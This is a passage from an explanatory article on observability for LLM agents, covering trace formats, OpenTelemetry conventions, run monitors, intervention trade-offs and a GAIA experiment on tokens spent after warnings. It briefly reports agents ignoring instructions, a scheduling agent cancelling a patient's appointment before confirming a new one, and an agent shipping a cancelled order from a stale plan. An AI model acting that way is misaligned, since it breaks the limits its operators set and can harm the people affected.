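# Observability for LLM agents: measuring wasted computation, diagnosing failures and acting during a run

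## What an agent run is and what gets recorded

Observability, in software engineering, is the ability to work out what a system did from the data it emits while running. A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading what they return. Observability for these agents means recording the model calls, tool calls and intermediate results of each attempt at a task, so that a person or a program can reconstruct how the agent reached its answer and what resources it used. The practice grew out of the monitoring of web services and uses much of the same vocabulary.

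Cost is one reason for the interest in observability. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an English word, and every step of a run uses more tokens. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The other reason is that agents often fail without any visible error. Operators, the people who build, run or answer for agent systems, read the records afterwards to find out what went wrong. People disagree about whether the same records can also be used to correct or stop a run in progress.

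### The agent loop

Software called the harness runs the model in a loop. It assembles a context, which contains the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns text and may request a tool call by giving the tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the context and sends the updated context to the model. A step is one model response, together with the tool calls it triggers and their results. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last. The model usually keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history at every step and the input grows during the run.

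Suppose an operator asks which of five cities had the fastest growth in cycling between 2015 and 2024. An agent called the orchestrator writes a plan to find yearly counts of bicycle trips, compute the growth rates and write the answer. It gives the first task to a search agent and the second to a code agent, which are subagents, each with its own context and loop. The search agent finds a table of counts with a footnote that one city tripled its number of counting stations in 2019. It runs the identical search again, then returns a summary that includes the counts but leaves out the footnote. The code agent correctly computes the growth rates from these counts. The city with the new stations comes out far ahead, and the orchestrator gives it as the answer.

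That answer is unsupported, because the jump reflects extra counters and may not reflect any extra cyclists. The plan depended on counts from different years being comparable. The footnote showed early on that they weren't, but the agents continued with the plan.

### From run to trace

A trace is the ordered record of everything the harness or other software logged during a run. Most of it consists of spans. A span is one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with a start, an end, a status, a set of named fields and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. Events are entries without a duration, such as an error message. The parent links turn a flat list into a tree. A shortened trace of the cycling run could look like this:

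| Span | Parent | Name | Seconds | Tokens in / out | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent orchestrator` | 40 | | whole run |
| 2 | 1 | `chat` | 5 | 1,800 / 250 | writes plan, delegates search |
| 3 | 1 | `invoke_agent search_agent` | 17 | | |
| 4 | 3 | `chat` | 3 | 1,100 / 60 | requests search |
| 5 | 3 | `execute_tool web_search` | 2 | | table with footnote |
| 6 | 3 | `chat` | 4 | 5,300 / 60 | requests same search |
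| 7 | 3 | `execute_tool web_search` | 2 | | same table |
| 8 | 3 | `chat` | 6 | 9,500 / 350 | summary without footnote |
| 9 | 1 | `chat` | 4 | 2,400 / 180 | delegates calculation |
| 10 | 1 | `invoke_agent code_agent` | 8 | | |
| 11 | 10 | `chat` | 4 | 1,500 / 220 | writes script |
| 12 | 10 | `execute_tool run_python` | 1 | | growth rates |
| 13 | 10 | `chat` | 3 | 1,800 / 120 | reports rates |
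| 14 | 1 | `chat` | 6 | 2,700 / 190 | final answer |

The second search added 4,200 tokens to the input of span 8, of which 60 were the request and 4,140 were a table the agent already had. The search agent used 16,370 of the run's 27,530 tokens, or about 60%, and none of that appears in the orchestrator's model calls. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) warns operators that in a run with several agents, the top level can show low token use while the subagents use most of the run's tokens. It recommends giving each subagent its own linked trace, which leaves the orchestrator's trace short enough to serve as an index.

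The layout follows real systems. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats and software for this kind of data, shows the same tree in *Inside the LLM Call*. In its example, a question to the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor produces an `invoke_agent` span above `chat` and `execute_tool` spans.

A program that watches a run live has only the prefix, the part of the run that has happened so far. After span 7, the prefix of the cycling run contains the footnote and the repeated search, but not yet the wrong answer. The program also receives the prefix late, because tracing software commonly sends a span only after its operation has finished, so span 1, the root of the tree, arrives last. Practitioners writing for CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, also advise buffering spans in memory and sending them in batches, so that no tool has to wait for the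 tracing system. If that system goes down, the operator loses records but the agent keeps working. This is sensible for reading traces afterwards, but anyone who wants to act within seconds will probably need a more direct connection to the harness.

### Three ways to capture a run

An operator can place a recording library inside the harness, where it wraps each model call and tool call and has access to timings, errors and parent links as they arise. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes a fragmented field, where some agent frameworks include this instrumentation and others rely on outside tools. AAIF reports that, among open harnesses, OpenHands has tracing built in, Goose can export traces, and OpenClaw offers an official plugin. The drawback, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), is that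 for each new framework engineers must find places to attach the library, map the framework's operations to standard names, test the output and maintain the instrumentation as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been trying out a team of agents for much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the resulting code.

A proxy is a server between the harness and the provider's programming interface (API). The operator typically changes one network address to send every request and response through the proxy, which works even when the harness is closed software. Because the harness resends the history with each model call, the proxy also records tool results, in the request after the tool runs. Researchers have used proxies to measure which parts of a run were removable. But a proxy does not directly record how long a tool took or which errors the harness handled by itself. Calls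 from the orchestrator and its subagents can also arrive interleaved and without parent links, so someone has to infer from the text which agent made each call.

The harness's own log files need no extra software and often contain the full text of the run. OpenHands, for example, stores each action and observation so that an operator can replay a session. However, formats differ between harnesses, and a transcript may lack the structure of a trace. AAIF describes Hermes, another open harness, as relying mainly on transcripts, with an open request from its community for stable identifiers and parent-child timing. A program can read a log file as the harness writes it but cannot use it to change the run, whereas a library or proxy sits in the path of the call and can hold it back.

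Providers have also begun to supply traces. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its model API, hosted agents and developer libraries.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Traces from different harnesses are comparable only if they use the same field names. The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI define a common set. `gen_ai.operation.name` holds the kind of operation, such as `chat` or `execute_tool`. `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` hold token counts, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` hold a tool's input and output, and `error.type` holds the class of any error. The input count should include tokens served from a provider's cache, and the output count should include reasoning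 tokens, according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. These cached and reasoning tokens also have their own fields, so adding up every token field counts them twice.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the operation name and the provider on every span that represents an agent's invocation. It requires some other fields under certain conditions, recommends token counts, and makes message texts opt-in. A trace can therefore follow the conventions and still lack the figures needed to measure waste.

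The names are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to version 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, libraries written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names by default, so two up-to-date installations may label the same thing differently. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, where they have the status "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of August 21, and the monthly summaries in Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) mention none through October.

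The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. AAIF reports that its July 2026 version standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace's identity from one program to the next. With those fields, a remote search tool's spans can join the same tree as the spans of the agent that called it.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses agent failures

Conventional service monitoring tracks whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how often it returns errors. In the cycling run, all 14 operations finished normally and none was slow, so a dashboard would show 14 successes.

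AAIF describes a sales and marketing agent at the company Port of Context that kept failing partway through its runs. The cause appeared to be an unreliable tool or poor model performance. The agent was pulling so much raw text into its context that it hit the provider's rate limit late in the run, after spending most of its budget, and nobody knew until someone counted the tokens. This failure produced a misleading error, but agent failures often produce no error at all. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of agent failures, that conventional methods, which look for unusual patterns in system logs, are inadequate for agent-specific failures such as a hallucinated plan. They add that an agent can finish a task without succeeding at it, as when a coding agent completes a software project but leaves it full of bugs.

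*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes a model that returns a thousand well-formed responses, each with a success status code, while their quality declines from the five-hundredth onwards. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and Liu, who works for a technology company, uses it to motivate the company's own health score, but it fits what practitioners report.

Better metrics close some of the gap. The CNCF practitioners recommend alerting when a session costs several times the agent's rolling average, and blocking identical consecutive tool calls. The block would have stopped the second search in the cycling run, but neither rule would have helped with the footnote, because leaving out a caveat uses no extra tokens and repeats no call. The practitioners also keep session identifiers out of their metrics, because thousands of distinct values can crash a metrics server, so an operator has to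 read the trace to find out what happened in a particular run.

### What a trace may lack

A complete trace of the cycling run contains the footnote in span 5 and the summary in span 8, but it may not record why the search agent dropped the footnote. A talk in the programme of Observability Summit North America (2026) criticises the OpenTelemetry conventions for capturing token counts and response times but not why an agent selected a specific tool. Models often produce reasoning text before they act, which would help, but access to it varies. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can usually log all of it, while commercial providers may return the full text, a summary, or only the number of reasoning tokens. Even the full text may be an unreliable account of what led to the choice.

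Operators also leave some data out on purpose, partly because prompts, tool arguments and results can contain personal data, passwords or company secrets. An older version of OpenTelemetry's conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, already required any library that captures prompts to provide a way to turn this off. Another reason is volume. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes the output of coding agents as expensive to store and hard to make sense of. AAIF advises storing metadata by default, such as document identifiers, versions and token counts, and keeping raw text only for sampled runs, failures or debugging. However, silent failures may not be recognized as failures, so their raw text may not be kept. With metadata alone, an operator could spot the repeated search by comparing fingerprints of the two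 queries, but would have no record of the footnote.

### Benchmarks and measures

A trace also doesn't show whether the agent's answer was right, so experiments on agent monitoring often use runs from benchmarks, which provide a way to check. GAIA is a set of 466 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, each with a short answer that a program can check. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and an agent succeeds if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. But a passing result gives little information about how the agent reached it. AAIF cites a 2026 study, AgentLens, which classed 10.7% of the passing runs in its sample of coding runs as lucky because the agent retried blindly, undid earlier progress or skipped verification.

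A monitor is a program or model that reads a run in progress and raises alarms. Suppose a monitor scores each run on how likely it is to succeed. It gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three runs that later succeed, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that later fail. Of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher score in five. The monitor's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

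To raise alarms, the operator has to pick a cut-off. If the monitor flags every run that scores below 0.5, it catches one of the two failures and wrongly flags one of the three successes. The false-positive rate, the share of would-be successes that the monitor flags, is 33%. A cut-off of 0.65 catches both failures at the same false-positive rate. The AUC is 0.83 at either cut-off because it depends only on how the scores rank the runs. How much a given false-positive rate matters depends on how often agents fail. If 80 out of 100 runs would succeed, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 10% flags 8 of those 80. If it also catches 12 of the 20 bad runs, 40% of its alarms are wrong.

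## Four views of what a trace is for

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the operator uses the alarm. If a developer reads the flagged run the next morning, a false alarm wastes some reading time, but if the harness stops the run, it may prevent a correct answer. An intervention is any change made to a run in progress because of an alarm, such as stopping the run, giving the agent a hint, rolling back to an earlier step or restarting. Researchers who work on agent traces disagree about whether interventions are worth the risk, and four positions cover most of the argument.

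### Traces are for people who debug agents

Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, point out that much of an agent's behaviour emerges while the program, the model and the tools interact, so the source code alone won't explain a failed run. A conventional debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line, shows details such as how the harness contacts the model's server, but little of the agent's reasoning. A raw log contains everything, but in one long sequence of prompts and outputs. Coding agents are harder still to debug because they typically work on a copy of the code and hand over their changes only if they consider the run a success, so after a failed run the developer has no intermediate versions to look at. Hutter and Pradel conclude that developers need a record organised around the agent's actions, with the controls of an ordinary debugger.

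The controls matter because reading a trace yields only a hypothesis. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes debugging as a loop in which the developer finds a suspicious message, changes it, watches what follows and revises the diagnosis. Their tool, AGDebugger, saves each agent's state before every message, so the developer can return the whole team to roughly that point. In the cycling run, a developer could go back to the search agent's summary, add the missing footnote and let the orchestrator continue. If the orchestrator then questioned the comparison, the developer would need to fix the instructions for writing summaries. If it still ranked the same city first, the orchestrator would be at least partly at fault.

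The main argument for leaving such judgements to people is that the judgements depend on context. Whether an omitted footnote is a fault depends on what the answer is for and what the agents were supposed to do, and a count of tokens or errors includes neither. Repairs also last longer when they are made after a run, because, as Wang and colleagues note, a revised prompt affects future runs and a correction during a run does not. If an agent runs thousands of times, the benefit of fixing one failure may far outweigh an afternoon's work.

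None of these researchers rules out using automatic signals to find errors. Epperson and colleagues want future tools to identify errors automatically because finding them by reading is slow, and AgentStepper already uses a language model to summarise each event in a sentence. Epperson and colleagues also concede that steering is easier for people who know how the agent works internally. They give the example of a browsing agent that handles only one task per instruction, so a reasonable request to visit three websites fails. A model may also respond differently each time, so a developer whose edit leads to the right answer may just have been lucky.

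### Warnings should redirect or stop a run

Repairing a prompt helps the next run but doesn't recover the computation the failed run used. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) define wasted computation as the tokens, tool calls, computation attempts and time used by runs that don't produce a usable answer that is grounded, meaning supported by the recorded evidence. They argue that failing runs often show signs of trouble before they end, while part of the budget remains, and that some of these signs require almost no computation to detect.

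The harness can count repeated actions, alternation between the same two actions, steps that find no new source or fact, and consecutive tool errors without another model call. After a warning about the repeated search in the cycling run, the orchestrator could try different search terms, require better evidence or stop. Li and colleagues wait until a run is complete before doing checks that take more compute, such as using another model to check whether the evidence supports the answer.

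Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) at Meta make a similar case from daily use in *Wink*. They describe an observer, itself built on a language model, that reads a coding agent's trace every few steps. When it finds the agent ignoring instructions, going in circles or repeatedly calling tools wrongly, it adds corrective guidance to the agent's context. The observer runs alongside the agent, so the agent never has to wait for it. Nanda and colleagues argue that better models won't necessarily make the observer unnecessary, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 departed from instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so the comparison supports only the general point that a newer model may not improve everything.

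Some failures also do irreversible damage. Wang and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent told to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code. If another patient takes the old slot before anyone reads the trace, the diagnosis comes too late to help. Wang and colleagues therefore want to detect and correct failures during the run, and they criticise current observability as "still largely designed for monitoring".

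Advocates of early warnings also qualify their position. Li and colleagues do not want warnings to stop runs automatically, because some runs that trigger them recover. Nanda and colleagues found that guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had already corrected itself.

### Predicting a failure does not prevent it

Suppose an operator attempts the same tasks with and without interventions. Some tasks that failed now succeed, and some that succeeded now fail. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, call the share of failures that become successes the recovery rate, *r*, and the share of successes that become failures the disruption rate, *d*. If *p* is the share of tasks that fail without interventions, the success rate changes by

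*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*).

The monitor at the end of the previous section flagged 12 of 20 runs that would fail and 8 of 80 that would succeed. Suppose that intervening rescues 3 of the 12 and spoils 4 of the 8. Then *r* is 3/20, or 15%, and *d* is 4/80, or 5%, so intervening helps only if the agent fails on more than 25% of its tasks. This agent fails on 20%, so the operator loses one success per hundred tasks. If the agent failed on 40% and *r* and *d* stayed the same, the operator would gain three.

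A more accurate monitor would flag fewer good runs and so lower *d*. But *r* also depends on whether the agent can use a correction, which the monitor does not control. Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer argue that the agent's reaction to an interruption matters more than the monitor's accuracy. A monitor that scores every step also has many chances to interrupt a good run. If each step had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, about 37% of good 15-step runs would have at least one.

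Vasudev and colleagues accept that interventions can bring modest gains where an agent fails on most of its tasks. They advise operators to run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without interventions, and to intervene only if the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. An alternative is to let several runs finish undisturbed and choose the best, though this means paying for all of them.

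A monitor can also predict success well without learning anything from how a run is going. Suppose an agent always solves one programming task and never solves another. A monitor that only tells the two tasks apart ranks every success above every failure, for an AUC of 1. The operator could have acted on the same information before the agent used any tokens. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a monitor can separate good from bad attempts at the same task.

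Even a monitor that passes this test has to produce better results than leaving the agent alone. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a budget of 75,000 tokens. If the harness abandons a run after 20,000, a new attempt has 55,000 left and starts without any of the first run's findings. If the new attempt needs 60,000, it fails, while the first might have succeeded. They distinguish this from a restart that keeps the abandoned run's code edits and so discards less.

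### Some waste needs no prediction

When a user changes the instructions halfway through a run, part of the work is already useless, and a monitor doesn't have to predict it. The agent now has an invalidated plan, which means that a new instruction, a failed tool or a new finding has overturned the plan's premises. Suppose that while the code agent is working, the user in the cycling example asks for growth since 2018 instead of 2015. The script for the old period is obsolete, but the table of yearly counts is still good. A system that had recorded what each piece of work depended on could cancel the script and keep the table.

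*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) applies this idea to the servers that run the models. In its example, a user tells a coding agent to keep an existing programming interface and change only the code behind it. Text written for the abandoned plan may still be waiting for delivery, and the processors may still be generating more. The intermediate results that the model computed while reading the code remain useful for the new plan. Simply cancelling and starting again can therefore waste computation both on finishing obsolete work and on repeating valid work. In the paper's design, the server first revokes the old plan's permission to affect anything, then passes on whatever is still valid. The agent's software decides that the plan has changed, and the server only carries out that decision.

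*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) is about plans that one agent stores and another carries out. For example, a planner writes a shipping plan from a recorded requirement, and a cancellation then changes the requirement. The second agent retrieves the latest requirement and the latest plan, but ships the order anyway because nobody has replaced the plan. The paper's remedy is to store each plan with the identifiers of the inputs used to write it. Before an action with outside effects, the system compares those identifiers with the current versions. If any input has changed, the system asks for a new plan once, and blocks the action if that plan also fails the check.

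The check depends on the links being accurate, and Chen and colleagues rely on the application's developers to record the inputs and declare which ones matter for an action. Changes to an input go unnoticed if the developers leave it out, and irrelevant changes trigger new plans if they declare too many. Such a check would probably have missed the original failure in the cycling run, because no recorded input changed when the footnote appeared.

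### How far the views are compatible

One system can combine several of these views. Both debuggers work on live runs as well as finished ones, and AgentStepper can pause an agent before or after each model call and tool call. A loop warning could therefore pause a run and let a developer decide what to do, if one is available. Wang and colleagues propose a similar division, in which monitoring supplies evidence, detection determines when to step in, diagnosis narrows down what to repair, and a separate stage makes the repair.

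The objections to prediction apply to some warnings more than others. When a loop detector raises an alarm, the agent has already repeated itself, whether or not the run would go on to fail. But the claim that stopping the run saves tokens is open to the same objections, because the saving depends on what the agent would have done next. Cancelling work on an abandoned plan is safer in this respect, since nobody wants that plan to succeed any more. However, ordering a new plan after an irrelevant change can disturb a good run, as a false alarm can.

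The views differ more in what they require of the record. A developer reading a failed run needs the full text but can wait for it. A live monitor needs data within seconds, though counts and fingerprints are often enough. Dependency checks need a record of what each step relied on, such as which search result a plan used. Ordinary traces often lack this information because the parent links between spans do not show it. Operators have to decide before the run whether to record these dependencies, because they may be unable to reconstruct them afterwards.

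### The questions that divide them

The remaining disagreements come down to five questions:

- What counts as waste? Li and colleagues count everything spent on a run without a usable, grounded answer, and nothing spent on a run with one. By that definition, a repeated search in a successful run wastes nothing, although removing it would have saved tokens. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with obsolete and repeated work, whatever the outcome of the run.
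- Can anyone locate the cause of a failure? Naming the agent and the step responsible is called failure attribution, and a lasting repair usually depends on it. In the cycling run, one reader might blame the search agent for dropping the footnote, and another the orchestrator for never asking whether the counts were comparable. Breaking a loop may require much less than a full diagnosis.
- Do people act better with traces? A developer can understand what an agent did and still not know which change would help, especially if someone else built the agent.
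- Does failure show early? Li and colleagues expect warning signs while there is still budget to save. Srinivasan and colleagues doubt that the early part of a run separates good from bad attempts at the same task.
- Does acting on a warning pay? A hint can end a loop without leading to a correct answer, and a stop can save tokens while lowering the success rate. The answer also depends on the stakes, since an operator may accept more spoiled runs from an agent that can cancel medical appointments than from one that only answers questions.

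## Tokens spent after the first warning

Li and colleagues ran a three-agent system on 165 questions from GAIA to test how early failing runs show signs of trouble. In the failed runs that triggered a warning, an average of 58.1% of the tokens came after the first warning. How many of those tokens an operator could save depends on how many successful runs also trigger warnings, and many did in this experiment.

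### The agents and their limits

At each step the orchestrator chooses whether to seek information, inspect a source, use the materials supplied with the task, call the execution agent, or give a final response. The search agent returns summaries of sources, and the execution agent processes task materials within time limits.

Every run was limited to eight orchestrator steps, eight tool calls and 30 seconds for each model request, with a soft ceiling of 25,000 tokens. These limits are tight for some of the questions. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) sorts the questions into three levels, roughly by how many steps and tools the question writers needed. Level 1 questions generally take no more than five steps, level 2 questions between five and ten, and level 3 questions any number. An agent's step is not the same as a person's, but some runs that hit the step limit may simply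 have needed more steps.

### Signals during a run

The system logs each event with a time, a type and the role of the agent involved. Simple counting over this log produces the warnings, which Li and colleagues call triage labels. There are four main signals:

- **Repeated actions.** The software reduces each action to a normalized signature, so that it can recognize the same action when it recurs. A repeated signature suggests a loop, and so do two signatures that alternate in the pattern A, B, A, B.
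- **Low information gain.** The software counts new web addresses and newly extracted facts. Several steps in a row with little of either count as stagnation.
- **Tool-failure streaks.** These are consecutive errors from tools. A related measure, the tool error rate, divides the number of tool results with an error status by the number of all tool results.
- **Budget pressure.** This signal concerns the tokens and tool calls a run has used, and one label combines it with low information gain. In a level-3 run about the Michaelis-Menten equation from biochemistry, the orchestrator repeatedly invoked the execution agent, which reported success but produced nothing decisive. The run triggered the combined label, among others, and hit the step limit after 27,293 tokens.

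Less frequent labels mark missing evidence, execution without usable output, and near-duplicate searches that the system blocked.

Li and colleagues do not give their thresholds, such as how many repeats make a loop. The OpenHands harness gives its own in a documentation page, *Stuck Detector*. It treats an agent as stuck after the same action has produced the same result four times or an error three times, or after two action-result pairs have alternated for six cycles. The 58.1% figure depends on the thresholds chosen. A lower threshold triggers warnings earlier, so more tokens count as spent after the first warning, but it also flags more runs that would have recovered.

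### Checks after the run

Loops and errors reveal little about whether the evidence supports the answer, so Li and colleagues check that once the run has finished. The basic checks are whether the trace contains any evidence and whether the answer cites it consistently. A further score estimates how much of the answer resembles the evidence:

Support = (1 / |*S*|) × Σ 1[max cos(*f*(*s*), *f*(*c*)) ≥ τ]

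*S* is the set of sentences in the answer, and the sum is over each sentence *s* in that set. The function *f* turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos measures how similar two such lists are. For each sentence, the software finds the most similar piece of evidence *c*. The bracket equals 1 if that similarity is at least τ and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues set τ to 0.65. If an answer has four sentences with best matches of 0.81, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.30, its support is 2/4, or 0.5.

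Similar wording does not guarantee support. "Trips rose by 14%" and "trips rose by 41%" would score as nearly identical, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss numerical errors. The method also suits GAIA poorly, because GAIA answers are meant to be a number or a few words, which leaves little to compare. Average support was 0.047 at level 1, 0.201 at level 2 and 0.000 at level 3, although 14 of the 26 level-3 runs ended with a usable answer.

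For ten traces, gpt-4.1-mini also scored the grounding between 0 and 1. It received the question, the answer and the recorded evidence, with instructions not to rely on its own knowledge. The correlation between the support score and the model's score was 0.431, which could easily be chance with only ten traces.

### The wasted-computation ratio

To compare runs that use different resources, Li and colleagues define the cost of a run as

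*C* = α*T* + β*H* + γ*R* + δ*X*

where *T* is the number of tokens, *H* the number of tool calls, *R* the number of retries and *X* the number of execution attempts. The coefficients α, β, γ and δ are the prices of one unit of each. The wasted-computation ratio is the total cost of the runs that ended without a usable result, divided by the total cost of all runs.

Suppose an operator pays 1 cent per 1,000 tokens, 1 cent per tool call, half a cent per retry and 2 cents per execution attempt:

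| Run | Tokens | Tool calls | Retries | Execution attempts | Outcome | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 3 | 0 | 1 | usable | 8 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 13 |
| B | 12,000 | 6 | 2 | 0 | failed | 12 + 6 + 1 + 0 = 19 |
| C | 10,000 | 2 | 0 | 3 | usable | 10 + 2 + 0 + 6 = 18 |

The ratio is 19/50, or 38%. If a tool call cost 5 cents, the three runs would cost 25, 43 and 26 cents, and the ratio would rise to 46%.

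Li and colleagues leave the coefficients unset, because prices, hardware and caching differ between operators, and they report no value for the ratio. Their results do give a lower bound for it if only tokens are counted. Of the 165 runs, 67 (41%) failed. Failed runs also tended to use more tokens than usable ones (correlation 0.267), so they must have used more than that share of all tokens.

The formula is also narrower than the written definition, which requires an answer to be both grounded and usable. A confident answer with no support adds nothing to the ratio.

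### How much came after the warning

The post-warning token fraction is the share of a run's tokens used after its first warning. In the cycling run, a detector could have raised an alarm at span 6, when the search agent requested the same search again. By then the agents had used 8,570 of their 27,530 tokens, so the fraction is 69%. If the harness had only blocked the second search, it would have saved at most the 4,140 tokens of the duplicate table, or 15%. The fraction measures what stopping the run would save. A milder intervention saves less because the agent needs some of the remaining tokens to finish.

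The fraction can also be high when the first warning comes past the middle of a run. When the harness resends a growing history at every step, later steps use more tokens than earlier ones. If the first step uses one unit of tokens, the second two and so on, a run of eight steps uses 36 units. If the first warning comes after the fifth step, the remaining three steps use 21 of those units, or 58%.

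Li and colleagues found the following:

| Level | Runs | Usable | Failed | Warned | Mean tokens per run | Mean share after first warning, warned failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 31 | 22 | 23 | 8,152 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 86 | 53 | 33 | 44 | 9,668 | 63.8% |
| 3 | 26 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 16,389 | 46.8% |
| All | 165 | 98 | 67 | 83 | 10,240 | 58.1% |

The 56 failed runs that triggered a warning used an average of 58.1% of their tokens after the first one, with a median of 61.1%. Another 11 runs failed without a warning, and counting them as zero lowers the average over all failed runs to 49%. Loop warnings appeared in 16, 31 and 9 runs at the three levels, so about two thirds of the warned runs had one.

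"Usable" means that the orchestrator produced a final response and marked it as usable. The cycling run would qualify, even though its answer was unsupported. In one of the GAIA runs, about James Beard award winners, the orchestrator inspected the same product page twice and gave a usable answer with almost no support in the evidence.

To see how often usable answers were right, Li and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini compare 30 of them, ten per level, with GAIA's reference answers. It accepted six at level 1, four at level 2 and two at level 3. If these rates hold for all the usable answers at each level, about 43 of the 165 runs, or 26%, gave a correct answer. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it is low compared with other agents' scores. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard, which uses the same 165 questions, lists two agents built on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025,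 at about 50%, and its best agent at 65%. GAIA's own leaderboard shows 93% on the separate test questions as of June 2026. The warnings therefore come from a weak agent under tight caps, and a stronger agent might fail in ways that these signals detect less often.

### A loop and a recovery

One level-1 question was about the indentation of a poem by Audre Lorde. The orchestrator sent the search agent the same request twice. It inspected the Poetry Foundation's page twice, then a page on another site twice, and then went back to the Poetry Foundation. Every call succeeded, so the tool error rate would not have revealed the problem. The run triggered a loop warning and a label for a blocked repeat search, and failed after 11,749 tokens.

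Stopping the agent after the first few repeats would probably have lost nothing in this case. A hint might not have produced the answer, though. Tools that convert web pages to plain text often discard the layout, and if this one did, the agent would not have seen the indentation however many poetry sites it visited.

The second run, at level 2, appears to use an example question from Mialon and colleagues. The question shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, according to Wikipedia in 2020. The orchestrator used the task material three times, searched for the standard and inspected Wikipedia. It then called the execution agent three times and got three errors, which triggered a tool-failure warning. The run still ended with a usable answer after 8,869 tokens, and its support score of 0.682 was far above the level 2 average.

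Li and colleagues present this as a case where good evidence justified continuing. In their listing, the agent had collected the evidence before the errors began. It never got the execution agent to work, so it probably did the short calculation without that agent's help. If the harness had stopped the run at the warning, it would have saved few tokens and lost the answer.

### What stopping at the first warning would do

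The ice-cream run was one of many. Li and colleagues do not publish a table of warnings against outcomes, but their counts are enough to construct one. The 83 warned runs include 56 failures, so the other 27 were usable:

| | Failed | Usable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 56 | 27 | 83 |
| Not warned | 11 | 71 | 82 |
| Total | 67 | 98 | 165 |

A published correlation provides a check on this arithmetic. For two yes-or-no variables, the ordinary correlation is called phi, and here it is

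(56 × 71 − 27 × 11) / √(83 × 82 × 67 × 98) = 0.550

Li and colleagues report exactly 0.550 for the correlation between having any warning and ending without a usable answer.

If the harness had stopped every run at its first warning, it would have caught 56 of the 67 failures (84%) but also ended 27 of the 98 usable runs, a false-positive rate of 28%. About a third of its stops would have ended usable runs.

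The saving from stopping every warned run depends on when the warnings came in the 27 usable runs, which Li and colleagues do not report. Suppose that 58.1% of the tokens in those runs came after the first warning, as in the failed runs, and that warned runs were of average length. Stopping all 83 warned runs would then save 29% of the tokens used in the experiment and lose 28% of the usable answers, so the number of tokens per usable answer would hardly change. Stopping 83 runs at random at the same point would save as many tokens but lose about 49 usable answers, so the warnings are better than chance. Warned runs were also probably longer than average, which would make the saving larger. But the 58.1% covers only failed runs, and automatic stopping would also end the runs that would have produced usable answers.

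Some of the lost answers would have been wrong. If the warned runs with usable answers were correct as often as the graded sample, stopping them would lose about 11 correct answers. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether the operator can use the saved tokens for another attempt.

Policies with fewer false alarms are possible. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping an agent as soon as it predicted that it could not finish saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. By comparison, losing 27 usable answers out of 165 runs is a drop of 16 points, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and definitions of success differ. *BAGEN* reports both the saving and the loss, which operators need to know.

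### Why warned runs recover

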